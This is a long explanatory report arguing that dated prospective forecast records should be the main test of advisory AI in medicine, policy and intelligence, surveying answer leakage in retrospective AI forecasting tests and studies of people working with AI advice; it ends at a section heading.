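# Prospective prediction records as the standard for judging AI advice in medicine, policy and intelligence

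## What a prospective prediction record is and why it is proposed

A prospective prediction record, or ledger, is a complete, dated list of forecasts that a person or machine fixed before anyone knew the outcomes, with the outcomes added later. This report examines the proposal that ledgers should be the main test of advisory AI, meaning systems whose output a person weighs before making a decision. One example is a hospital program that warns a nurse about a patient's rising risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Another is a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text) when a finance ministry asks it how a tax rise will affect prices, or when an intelligence analyst asks it whether a truce is likely.

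Institutions are adopting such systems quickly, though someone still has to judge whether the advice is good. In *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, said it cannot wait for a risk-free approach.

A forecast here is a probability attached to a question that nobody can answer yet, and the outcome is the eventual answer. Most tests of AI systems involve no forecasts in this sense because they are retrospective. They use cases whose outcomes people already knew when the test ran, such as old patient charts with the diagnosis on file. A replay test, also called backtesting or pastcasting, is a retrospective test that imitates forecasting. The tester gives the system only material from before a chosen past date and asks what happened next. Replays are attractive because they give a score the same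 day, but the answer already exists and can reach the system, a fault known as leakage. A prospective record avoids this because the system makes each forecast before the answer exists.

### What one entry contains

The three entries below are invented, one for each field, to show the parts that an entry needs.

| Part | Medicine | Public policy | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Will this patient, now on a general ward, develop sepsis within 24 hours? | Will consumer prices in October 2026 be more than 3% above their level in October 2025, the month a sales-tax rise took effect? | Will State A and State B begin a ceasefire by 30 November 2026? |
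| Probability | 12% | 35% | 15% |
| Time of forecast | 3 November 2026, 14:05 | 20 September 2025, 09:00 | 1 September 2026, 12:00 |
| System version | Ward model 3.2, with the settings of 1 November | Language model released in August 2025, saved prompt, web search on | Language model released in July 2026, saved prompt, a fixed file of 212 reports |
| Settlement rule | Yes if two doctors, blind to the forecast, agree that the chart shows a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on the SOFA scale of organ failure within the 24 hours | The first figure that the national statistics office publishes; later revisions do not count | Yes if both governments publicly announce a halt to all fighting that starts by midnight on the date; a local or humanitarian pause does not count |
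| Outcome | Yes | No (2.6%) | No (a 48-hour pause for aid convoys only) |

Outsiders tend to underrate the settlement rule. Without the clause on humanitarian pauses, colleagues could argue for weeks over whether the aid convoys made the forecast wrong. The start date in the inflation entry matters too, though less obviously. Measuring from September 2025 instead of October would include the tax rise itself in the figure, which could turn the No into a Yes.

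The version matters because a product can keep its name while its model, prompt or search tool changes. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) describes its own test as retrospective and lists what a prospective one would have to timestamp before anyone collects the papers that supply the answers: the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the prompts, the inputs and the forecasts.

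A single entry shows little. The sepsis patient fell ill after a forecast of 12%, but the forecast may still have been good, since about 12 in every 100 patients at that level of risk will fall ill. Judging the forecasts requires many entries, with none left out. A vendor that publishes only its 40 best forecasts out of 400 makes its record look better than it is.

Working prediction records for AI already exist. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes one in which AI agents give probabilities for yes-or-no questions taken from Polymarket, a betting market on world events. Each agent submits sealed forecasts to a public blockchain before a deadline, and the outcomes come from a source that the organisers do not control. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov built it partly because whoever controls a private record can publish the flattering entries and suppress the rest. Polymarket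 supplies both the questions and the rules for settling them, whereas a hospital ward or a ministry has to write its own.

### The precedent in science

The ledger closely resembles preregistration, which scientists have used for years. Researchers post their study design and analysis plan to a public registry before they see the results. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* describes three features of the practice: researchers specify the plan beforehand, post it where others can find it before they observe any outcome, and report every analysis they planned. The ledger's counterparts are, respectively, the forecast with its settlement rule, the timestamp, and the ban on dropping entries.

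*The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) makes the best-known argument for the practice. It distinguishes prediction from what it calls postdiction, which is explaining results already in hand. People easily confuse the two because hindsight bias makes an event seem more foreseeable once it has happened. Vague predictions make the confusion worse. A researcher who predicts that a treatment will "improve health" and then measures five aspects of health can later point to whichever one improved, and may sincerely remember having had that one in mind.

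Nosek and colleagues add a second mechanism, which does not require people to deceive themselves about what they remember. Any dataset allows many defensible choices about which cases to exclude, which variables to combine and which test to run. If the data influence those choices, the usual statistics can no longer be interpreted in the standard way, because nobody can count the analyses the researcher would have run had the data looked different. Someone testing an AI system on old cases has the same freedom, and perhaps more, in choosing the questions, prompt, model version and scoring method.

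Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. None of those 30 had registered in advance, and seven never specified a main outcome. All 25 later trials had registered, and only two (8%) reported a benefit on their main outcome. Selective reporting is a plausible cause of the difference, because 12 of the later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their declared main outcome. Without registration, they could have presented that measure as the main outcome and reported a success.

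However, this is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin discuss the possibility that fewer effective heart drugs were reaching trials. Nosek and colleagues concede that preregistration's benefits have not yet been proven experimentally. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* cites a check of 16 preregistered psychology papers, which found that researchers frequently departed from their plans. The role of hindsight bias is also in dispute. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* quotes Hartmut Blank and colleagues, who object that researchers have taken for granted that they need protection against it.

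A ledger avoids some of these problems, since a written, dated probability of 35% leaves little to misremember. It also goes further than preregistration, which fixes only the plan of a study, by fixing the answers before the outcomes occur. This matters especially for AI, because a laboratory could register a flawless plan for running a model on questions about last year's news, follow it exactly, and still be testing a model trained on that news.

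*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) illustrates the difference. It addresses the problem of researchers trying one model setting after another until a result looks significant. On 25 March 2026 the team registered its datasets, 11 model configurations and rules for excluding data, then ran the protocol on six models released afterwards. This guards against picking a convenient setting, but it tests new models on datasets that already existed.

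### The exact proposal

An institution's main evidence for deciding whether to rely on an AI system's advice in medicine, public policy or intelligence should be a prospective record of the system's forecasts, scored by rules written in advance.

Calling the ledger the main standard means that it takes precedence when it disagrees with a retrospective test. A system without a ledger has not yet shown that its forecasts deserve reliance, however well it does on old cases. Old cases are still an easy way to weed out bad systems, and an institution may have other reasons to reject a system that forecasts well, such as that it invents references.

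Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI systems and so has a stake, takes a similar position in describing its FutureEval programme. It says that live forecasting shows how far to trust an AI that calls an event likely or a risk small enough to ignore, and that the answers cannot leak because nobody has them yet. There is also an institutional reason that predates today's AI. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) observed that politicians blame agencies for both false alarms and missed warnings, and argued for measures of accuracy that both parties would accept. If the parties agree on a measure before the result is known, it is hard to replace it afterwards with a more convenient one.

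Two weaker claims often accompany the proposal and are easily mistaken for it. The first is that track records are useful, which few people would deny. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), for example, describes a possible browser tool that rates public figures on their past statements. It separately describes a set of tests that would score AI systems on calibration (whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time), clarity, resistance to flattery and other virtues. The plan does not rank prediction records above other evidence. The browser tool would also gather statements retrospectively, and Forethought worries that people would delete those that later looked bad. A ledger prevents such deletions by recording predictions from the start.

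The other weaker claim is that leaked tests are bad. This is also true, but it does not justify the proposal, because the natural response to a leaky test is to fix it. People who believe in well-sealed replays can object to leakage too. A defense of the proposal has to show either that replays cannot be sealed well enough or that even a sealed replay lacks something a live record has.

### Rival positions

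Much advice contains no prediction, which is the best reason for judging the quality of the reasoning instead. A doctor may ask which of two diagnoses fits the symptoms, and an analyst may ask whether a country has a weapons programme now. *Assessing estimative accuracy* argues for scoring intelligence estimates, but it counts judgments about present affairs among them and treats accuracy as one component of their quality. Judgments about the present can still go into a prediction record if the truth is likely to come out later. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, found many people in the US intelligence community unwilling to measure accuracy and more comfortable with critical review. The official US standards for analysis also lean towards judging the reasoning. According to *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, they rest on the assumption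 that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments.

That assumption is partly true. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, had a language model look for sixty patterns of reasoning in more than 55,000 written explanations from a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The resulting score correlated with accuracy at 0.19 for single forecasts and at 0.51 for forecasters over a season. Reasoning is therefore some evidence of accuracy, and it is available before a newcomer has a record. The previous year's accuracy was better for ranking forecasters, though. Human raters did worse than the language model and seem to have rewarded length. Their ratings correlated at 0.62 with a measure of length, which was almost unrelated to a forecast's accuracy. People wrote those explanations, and the link may well be weaker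 for AI advice because a language model can produce long, careful-looking reasoning on request. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) scores outcomes and reasoning separately, partly because models can reach a right answer by flawed steps.

Clinical researchers ask for more than accuracy. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI as an intervention* that a medical AI system acts on patients much as a treatment does, so it should be judged by whether patients do better. Randomised trials measure that directly by assigning some patients to care with the system and others to care without it. Joshi and colleagues criticise retrospective accuracy scores, but their criticism also applies to prospective records, because a sepsis warning can be accurate every time and still help nobody if the nurses had already noticed. They grant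 that trials are expensive and recommend a silent trial beforehand, in which the system runs on live patients while staff cannot see its output. If a silent trial keeps every dated forecast, it produces a prospective record.

The dispute is narrower among researchers who study AI forecasting. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe the "gold standard" as putting open questions to a system, waiting for the outcomes, and scoring the answers. They add that researchers seldom do this because the wait can last months or years. They are writing about forecasting skill, and do not say that a hospital or a ministry should base decisions on such a score. They warn that the results of even a sound evaluation may not carry over to practice, because forecasting platforms favour questions that competitive forecasters enjoy.

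FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes using replays of settled questions to develop a forecasting system and live tournaments as the "test of record". The company, writing about its own product, replays 1,907 questions, each with a store of web pages that it saved before the answer was known. One pass costs about $2,000 and gives results within hours, and FutureSearch reports that rankings from replays track rankings from live questions. It still uses live tournaments because a team that keeps adjusting its system to a benchmark can end up fitting the benchmark. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, is more cautious about replays. It accepts them as a development tool but distrusts replay-based claims that AI has matched superforecasters (people selected for top records in forecasting tournaments) until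 someone repeats the result on live questions.

FutureSearch and the proposal agree on the final check. They could still disagree about cases where no tournament covers the subject, or where a decision is due this spring but the outcome won't be known for ten years. In those cases a replay may be the only forecasting test available, and its value depends on how well its builders have kept the answers out of it.

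## How retrospective tests leak the answer

A replay test measures forecasting only if nothing from after the chosen date reaches the model, and in practice a good deal does. Paleka and colleagues describe three ways in. The timing of the test can give away an answer, a search engine can return later pages, and the model's training data can run past the date that its developer states. A tester who closes one of these can easily miss the others. (Hospital records have a further leak, since a doctor's orders often reveal what the doctor already suspects.)

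### Questions that give away their answers

A retrospective test can leak answers because it includes only questions that have already been settled. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller knows the answer, it must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could yet know that it was no. The same can happen in a real test. In 2021 a forecaster could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. She died in 2022, so a tester in 2025 has a settled question and may include it. A model that works out that it is taking the test in 2025 can rule out a yes without knowing anything about her health.

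How often a retrospective test leaks the answer depends on how the tester picks questions. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues built a dataset from questions that had settled between June 2023 and January 2024. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. It could have settled that early only if the answer was yes, so its inclusion revealed the answer. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of that dataset and at least 10% of another, by Tao and colleagues. If it revealed a tenth of the answers to a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.20 (the squared gap between probability and outcome, so lower is better), the forecaster's score would improve to 0.18. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* accepts that 0.02 is a large margin. Testers can avoid the flaw by keeping only questions for which they could by now have confirmed either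 answer.

Testers who run short of old questions often have a language model write new ones from news articles. In 2025, for example, the model might write questions that someone could have asked in 2024. But news articles mostly report things that happened. One question, from a set by Dai and colleagues, asks whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, and the precise detail suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the set is too specific in this way, though they call the judgment subjective.

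Questions written afterwards also miss some outcomes. If a company closes early in 2025, few later articles mention it, so hardly anyone will write a question about its revenue that autumn. Someone writing questions in 2024 could reasonably have asked about it, and the correct answer would have been zero.

To detect giveaways in the wording, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on earlier questions from Dai's set and tested it on later ones, without any news articles. Its training data could not have included the later outcomes, and it was too weak to forecast much. Its accuracy still reached up to 80% on four-option questions, where guessing gets 25%. On yes-or-no questions that people had written for the platforms Metaculus and Manifold, its accuracy was only 55% and 59%, against 50% for guessing. Adding an altered copy of each question with the opposite outcome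 removes some of the bias towards yes, but nobody would have asked most of the questions in advance.

### Searches that return the future

Most AI forecasters search the web before they answer. In a replay, the usual safeguard is the search engine's date filter, which El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For each of 393 settled Metaculus questions, they had a language model write 10 to 20 searches and limited Google's results to pages from before the day the question opened. They did the same on DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results for 389 questions. A language model then graded more than 73,000 pages for information from after the cutoff.

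About a third of the pages contained some leaked information. At least one page held a major clue to the outcome for 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, and at least one gave the answer outright for 41% on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Two people checked the model's grades on 134 pages and agreed exactly with 76% of them. Most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

To test how this affects scores, the researchers took 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. They gave different selections of pages to gpt-oss-120b, an open model with a knowledge cutoff before 2025.

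| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Only pages free of later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Only pages with a major clue or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages with the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

Guessing 50% every time scores 0.25. More than 70 clean pages per question barely improved the model's forecasts, while fewer than five pages that leaked the answer more than halved its error. The result overstates how much leaks distort an ordinary retrospective test, because the experiment used only questions for which a search had already found the answer. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages the same way both times.

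The leaks have ordinary causes, such as page updates and sidebars. Google's filter let through a database of North Korean missile tests that first appeared in 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches through 2023. An article from 2016 had a sidebar reporting a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023, so checking the page's own date would not have revealed the leak. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without listing a war, which makes it almost certain that there was none by 2024. Leaks were more common with older cutoffs, presumably because pages had had more time to change. El Lahib and colleagues found later information in about 46% of Google's pages for questions from 2021 and 2022, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

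*LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tried to catch leaks after the search. Two AI fact-checkers examined each news item, and the system kept it only if both agreed that it was true and agreed on when it became public. Human specialists then audited 500 cases. They found that 43 (8.6%) revealed later information without the fact-checkers and eight (1.6%) did with them, five of those by a single day. Even with the fact-checkers, a forecaster who reads 50 items, each with an independent 1.6% chance of leaking, is more likely than not to see at least one leak.

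Removing pages that leak the answer can also inflate a system's score. An earlier version of such a page may have pointed to the wrong answer and misled forecasters at the time, but a system tested without the page can't be misled by it.

Ranking is the hardest part of search to clean up. Google ranks old pages by what is relevant today. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, they got an article on how the Electoral College works, which has little to do with that date apart from the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. A search for "wuhan" before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. A page-by-page audit would miss this bias, because it can affect which pages appear even when none of them contains later information. Searching a frozen copy of the web stops pages from changing, but El Lahib and colleagues point out that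 the bias remains if live search still ranks them.

### What the model remembers

A system with no search tool can still have learned the answer in training. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff for most models to warn users that answers may be out of date, but it does not guarantee that a model has seen nothing about later events. Some cutoffs may cover only the main training data and not the human feedback that developers collect later. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It answered that it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the right date and city. This is not conclusive, because press reports in October had discussed a visit and the model may have guessed the day.

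The evidence is much stronger for economic data. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for past figures, giving it only the name of the series and the date. For US unemployment, its average error was 0.03 percentage points between 1990 and the model's cutoff, and 0.26 after the cutoff. For monthly changes in payrolls, the average error rounded to zero over the last ten years before the cutoff and was 97% afterwards. A replay that asked GPT-4o to "forecast" payrolls in 2019 would mostly test its memory.

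Researchers often try to prevent this leakage by telling the model to ignore what it learned after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether quarterly economic growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for quarters between then and its actual training cutoff. For quarters after that cutoff, it was right 40% of the time, though that figure rests on very few quarters.

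*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same remedy on nine models, using 477 settled questions from Metaculus. 201 had settled before every model's cutoff and 276 after every model's cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If this had worked fully, the models would have done about equally well on both groups. The instruction closed 48% of the performance gap between the groups. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage.

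The models' explanations did not reveal the problem. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, more than 98% of it contained no reference to later events, yet the advantage on older questions remained. Models trained specifically for reasoning referred to later events slightly less often but had a larger advantage, 0.097 in Brier score compared with 0.067 for the other models.

Metaculus's human forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, so a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain the models' gap. The models may also have had fresher background knowledge for the earlier questions, which would help even if they remembered no outcomes. The instruction ruled out background knowledge from after January 2023 too, so it failed whether the models used that knowledge or remembered outcomes. But we can't tell from the gap how much of the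 models' advantage came from memorised answers.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a stricter approach, in which a supervising program checks each claim in the model's reasoning against the date and has the model write a new answer from the claims that pass. This should remove leaks that the model writes down, but Li's clean-looking explanations are a reason to doubt that it removes the rest.

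Hiding names and dates also works poorly. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed companies, numbers, places and dates from executives' opening remarks on calls with investors. GPT-4o still identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from a text about production delays and plans for more advertising. It recognised every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

### Why the score alone cannot settle it

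Lopez-Lira and colleagues also argue more generally that once a model has been trained on an outcome, its answers about that outcome cannot reveal its forecasting skill. The tester wants the forecast the model would have given had its training stopped at the past date, but nobody can observe that forecast. A right answer may come from good reasoning or from memory, and a wrong one may come from poor forecasting or from a model that has memorized the outcome but answers as if it had not. Collecting more answers does not resolve this ambiguity.

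Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, prove a similar result for average scores. A Brier score cannot be worse than 1, so a model that scores 0.10 on a replay of events from before its cutoff could score anywhere from 0.10 to 1 without leakage. Adding more questions of the same kind does not narrow this range. The range is a worst case that assumes almost nothing about how models learn, and they also show that outside information can narrow it a great deal.

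Even a faint memory of an outcome can make a model's forecasts look much more accurate. Suppose that, without any memory of the outcome, the model would give 40% to an event that then happened, for a squared error of 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error drops by three-quarters, to 0.09. In general, if memory moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the outcome, the squared error falls by *w*(2 − *w*) times its original value. The inflation is therefore largest for events that surprised people and that the training data covered well. Those may be the events on which an intelligence agency most wants to test a system.

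### Detecting memory

The usual check compares a model's scores before and after its cutoff and treats a drop as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie ran a check of this kind on five leading models, using only questions that had settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five failed, even though none could have memorised an answer. Scores can fall over time without any leak because models legitimately know more about the months around their cutoff, and that knowledge becomes outdated.

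Timing helps to separate staleness from leakage. A model's knowledge should go stale gradually, but memorised outcomes stop at the training cutoff, so a sudden drop in performance there points to leakage. Zhang and Stadie tested this by planting a leak. They trained two copies of a model on the same text, except that news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and not for the other. On questions with no such documents, the copies scored about the same. A single document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. The test found a clear drop at the right date in the copy with the leak and none in the other.

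Zhang and Stadie found less leakage in commercial models than the usual check would suggest. GPT-5.5 showed a drop of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. Five models with suspicious scores showed no significant leakage at the dates tested, although those tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.1.

Simpler tests only change the prompt. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) starts by asking a model for an outcome given only a company's name, ticker symbol and date. If the model's forecasts are more accurate specifically when it seems to recall the outcome, memory is probably contributing. For the open model Llama 3.3, this link between recall and accuracy disappeared for outcomes after its training cutoff.

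*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checks whether models forecast from memory by changing only the date attached to the data. A model is given the interest rate, growth and inflation of May 2005, forbidden to use later knowledge, and asked for the interest rate a year ahead. It is then given the same figures as if they came from a date well after its release. A model that relies only on the figures should give the same range of forecasts both times. None of the models tested passed. Even a pass would not have ruled out memory, because the test can fail to detect it.

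### The FiveThirtyNine claim

In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (September 2024), Phan, Zeng and colleagues introduced FiveThirtyNine, a forecasting system built on GPT-4o that they called superhuman. They tested it on 177 Metaculus questions that had already resolved, and it was right 87.7% of the time, against 87.0% for the platform's crowd. To keep the answers from the system, they relied on GPT-4o's stated knowledge cutoff of October 2023 and a date limit on the articles the system could read.

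Both safeguards soon looked weak. In the online discussion *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a reader tried one of the team's examples, whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024, with Google's date filter set to 1 October 2023. The first result was a misdated page. GPT-4o also had information that Mike Johnson had become Speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, which was the subject of a question in the dataset.

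Halawi then ran the team's code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The system did clearly worse than the crowd, with a Brier score of 0.195 against 0.141. FutureSearch added that even on the original questions, the system had beaten the crowd only after a statistical adjustment to its probabilities, and the crowd's forecasts were not adjusted. FutureSearch disclosed an interest in the matter, since a simple superhuman forecaster would make much of its own work obsolete. Halawi's rerun was informal. Question difficulty does not explain the system's loss, because the system and the crowd forecast the same questions, but the rerun cannot show how much of the original result came from leaks.

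The episode is weak evidence about today's systems. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its live benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from a single round in 2024. The dispute is about the human baseline rather than leaked answers, because the questions were unresolved when the models answered. But a model can still copy the odds from a betting market.

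### What a leaky test can still show

A model with an inflated score may still be a good forecaster. Paleka and colleagues concede they have not proved that fixing the flaws would lower the published results. A leaky test may also rank systems correctly if the leaks help them all about equally, as might happen when a question could only have been settled by now if the answer was yes. FutureSearch reports that its replay rankings track its live ones, which is consistent with this.

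Retrospective tests can misrank models with different training cutoffs, because one model may have seen answers in training that another has to predict. Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 0.204, where lower is better. On questions from after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead, at 0.21 against 0.23. Someone who chose between them using the older questions would probably have picked the weaker forecaster.

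The surest way to rule out memory in a replay is to use only questions that settled after the model's release, provided nobody has since updated the model or its standing instructions. A less strict option is to use questions that settled at least a few months after the stated cutoff. Neither method prevents a model from finding the answers through search, which is how gpt-oss-120b read the answers to questions from after its own cutoff. A few clean questions also aren't enough to show that a model answered a large set of older ones by skill rather than memory, because a small sample can easily miss a substantial difference between the two.

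Clean questions are also getting scarcer. Developers now set cutoffs closer to release and replace their models sooner, so testers have a shorter period to draw questions from and must favour those that settle quickly. A ministry may want to know how well a model released this spring predicts the effects of a tax three years ahead, but no three-year question asked since the model's release can have settled yet.

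## Choosing whose judgment is scored and on which questions

Forecasts made before the outcome occurs can't draw on leaked answers, but a record of them can still measure the wrong thing. The nurse or official who receives the advice may ignore it, so the institution could score the model alone, the person alone, or the person using the model, and the results may differ.

### Separating the model from the person

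To tell these apart, the institution logs the model's probability and asks the person for their own before and after they see it. It also chooses at random who receives the advice, and the others answer twice without it. People improve on second thoughts, and news may arrive between the two answers, so a before-and-after comparison without this control group would attribute both effects to the model.

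Suppose an analyst answers four yes-or-no questions (the figures are invented):

| Outcome | Analyst before advice | Model | Analyst after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| No | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Yes | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| No | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Brier score | 0.193 | 0.125 | 0.170 |

The model's advice improves the analyst's predictions, but they are still less accurate than the model's. The analyst moved only partway toward the model's prediction when it was right, ignored it once, and moved partway toward it when it was wrong. If the control group improved by 0.010 just from answering twice, the advice would account for only a little over half of the analyst's improvement.

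Results like this are common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI on many kinds of task. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those the pair did worse than the better partner by 0.35 standard deviations. The other comparisons could not have detected this shortfall. Picking the better partner after seeing the results slightly overstates that partner's performance. The team's earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), found that pairs gained when the person was the stronger partner and lost when the AI was.

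People both underrate and overrate AI advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that participants gave too little weight to AI recommendations that were often more accurate than their own first assessments. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions.

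A model can also be worth consulting even if it forecasts worse than the institution does. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) combined forecasts from four language models with existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models on 4,974 questions. The best language model alone scored 0.095, the existing forecasts 0.076 and the combination 0.073, where lower is better.

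A model's value depends on whether it disagrees with the existing forecast in a useful direction. Let *e* be the error of the existing forecast (its probability minus the outcome) and *d* the model's probability minus the existing one. Adding the best fixed multiple of *d* to the existing forecast lowers the average Brier score by (mean of *d* × *e*)² / (mean of *d*²). A model whose disagreements are unrelated to the existing errors adds nothing. The test was a replay, and on a later set of 1,173 questions the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Tiwari and colleagues also found that the gain from combining forecasts fell by about half when the models were shown the existing forecast first. A record should therefore use forecasts that the model made before it was shown anyone else's.

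Asking people to forecast before they see the advice can change how they use it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, and others had to record a provisional answer first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right, and rarely changed their minds. If a hospital normally shows the AI's output immediately but asks everyone in its study to forecast first, it will be studying a way of working that it doesn't use. It can avoid this by asking only a random subset for the earlier forecast, since comparing the final forecasts of advised and unadvised staff doesn't require an earlier one.

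*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) uses data from 227 radiologists in three versions of the design. In the first, 159 radiologists read different chest X-rays with and without AI. In the second, 33 read the same cases both ways in separate sessions. In the third, 35 read 50 cases without AI and then again with it, so any gain could come from the AI or from the second look. Across all three groups, accuracy rose only from 90.09% without AI to 90.61% with it. Accuracy here means agreement with the averaged opinion of five experts, which may differ from what the patients actually had.

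### Experiments with forecasting assistants

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested AI assistance in forecasting with 991 people recruited online. In November 2023, the participants forecast six quantities for the end of the year, such as the rouble's exchange rate and the number of migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean in December. One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model, DaVinci-003, instructed not to forecast.

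Average errors were 24% lower than the control group's among participants given a good GPT-4-Turbo assistant and 28% lower among those given a deliberately bad one, but the difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant. When the researchers dropped a question about Bitcoin's hash rate (the computing power of its network), which some participants may have confused with its price, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%. However, the researchers chose this exclusion after seeing the data.

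The bad assistant still helped people, even though it was a terrible forecaster itself. When the researchers asked it directly about the number of migrants, its answer was nearly six times the true number. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty may itself have helped. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that the experiment did not isolate the cause.

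The experiment randomly assigned the advice but did not record participants' forecasts on the main questions beforehand. GPT-4-Turbo helped them more than a weak chatbot that would not forecast, but there was no group without AI, so the gain over working unaided could be larger or smaller than the gain over the weak chatbot. The experiment also did not test whether participants outperformed the assistant working alone.

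A small pilot from 2026 makes both comparisons. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, had 78 people forecast live Polymarket questions in teams of three, some with a language model and some without. People without AI had an average Brier score of 0.147, and the models alone averaged 0.055. Ming sorted the people with AI into three groups according to how they had used it:

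| How people used the model | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly adopted its answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Checked a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned through the question with it | 9 | 0.038 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136 overall, slightly better than people without it and far worse than the models. Two of the groups had very few people, and Ming sorted people into groups after watching how they worked, so a replication could easily produce different results.

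Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, ran a larger prospective test. While fundraising was still open, they asked language models, 346 managers and three trained investors which of 30 Kickstarter projects would raise more money. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the result, while the people's correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Hybrids of people and models did no better than the best model.

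A sensible default is to score the model alone on every question and the person with the model on a random sample. The model's record grows faster and is easier to compare across institutions. But a hospital that wants to know whether its nurses judge risk better with the model's warnings needs the nurses' own forecasts and a control group. If nurses using the model do worse than the model alone, the hospital may need to change who handles which cases. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a study of radiologists that recommended giving many cases either to a person without AI or to the AI without a person.

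### Turning advice into questions

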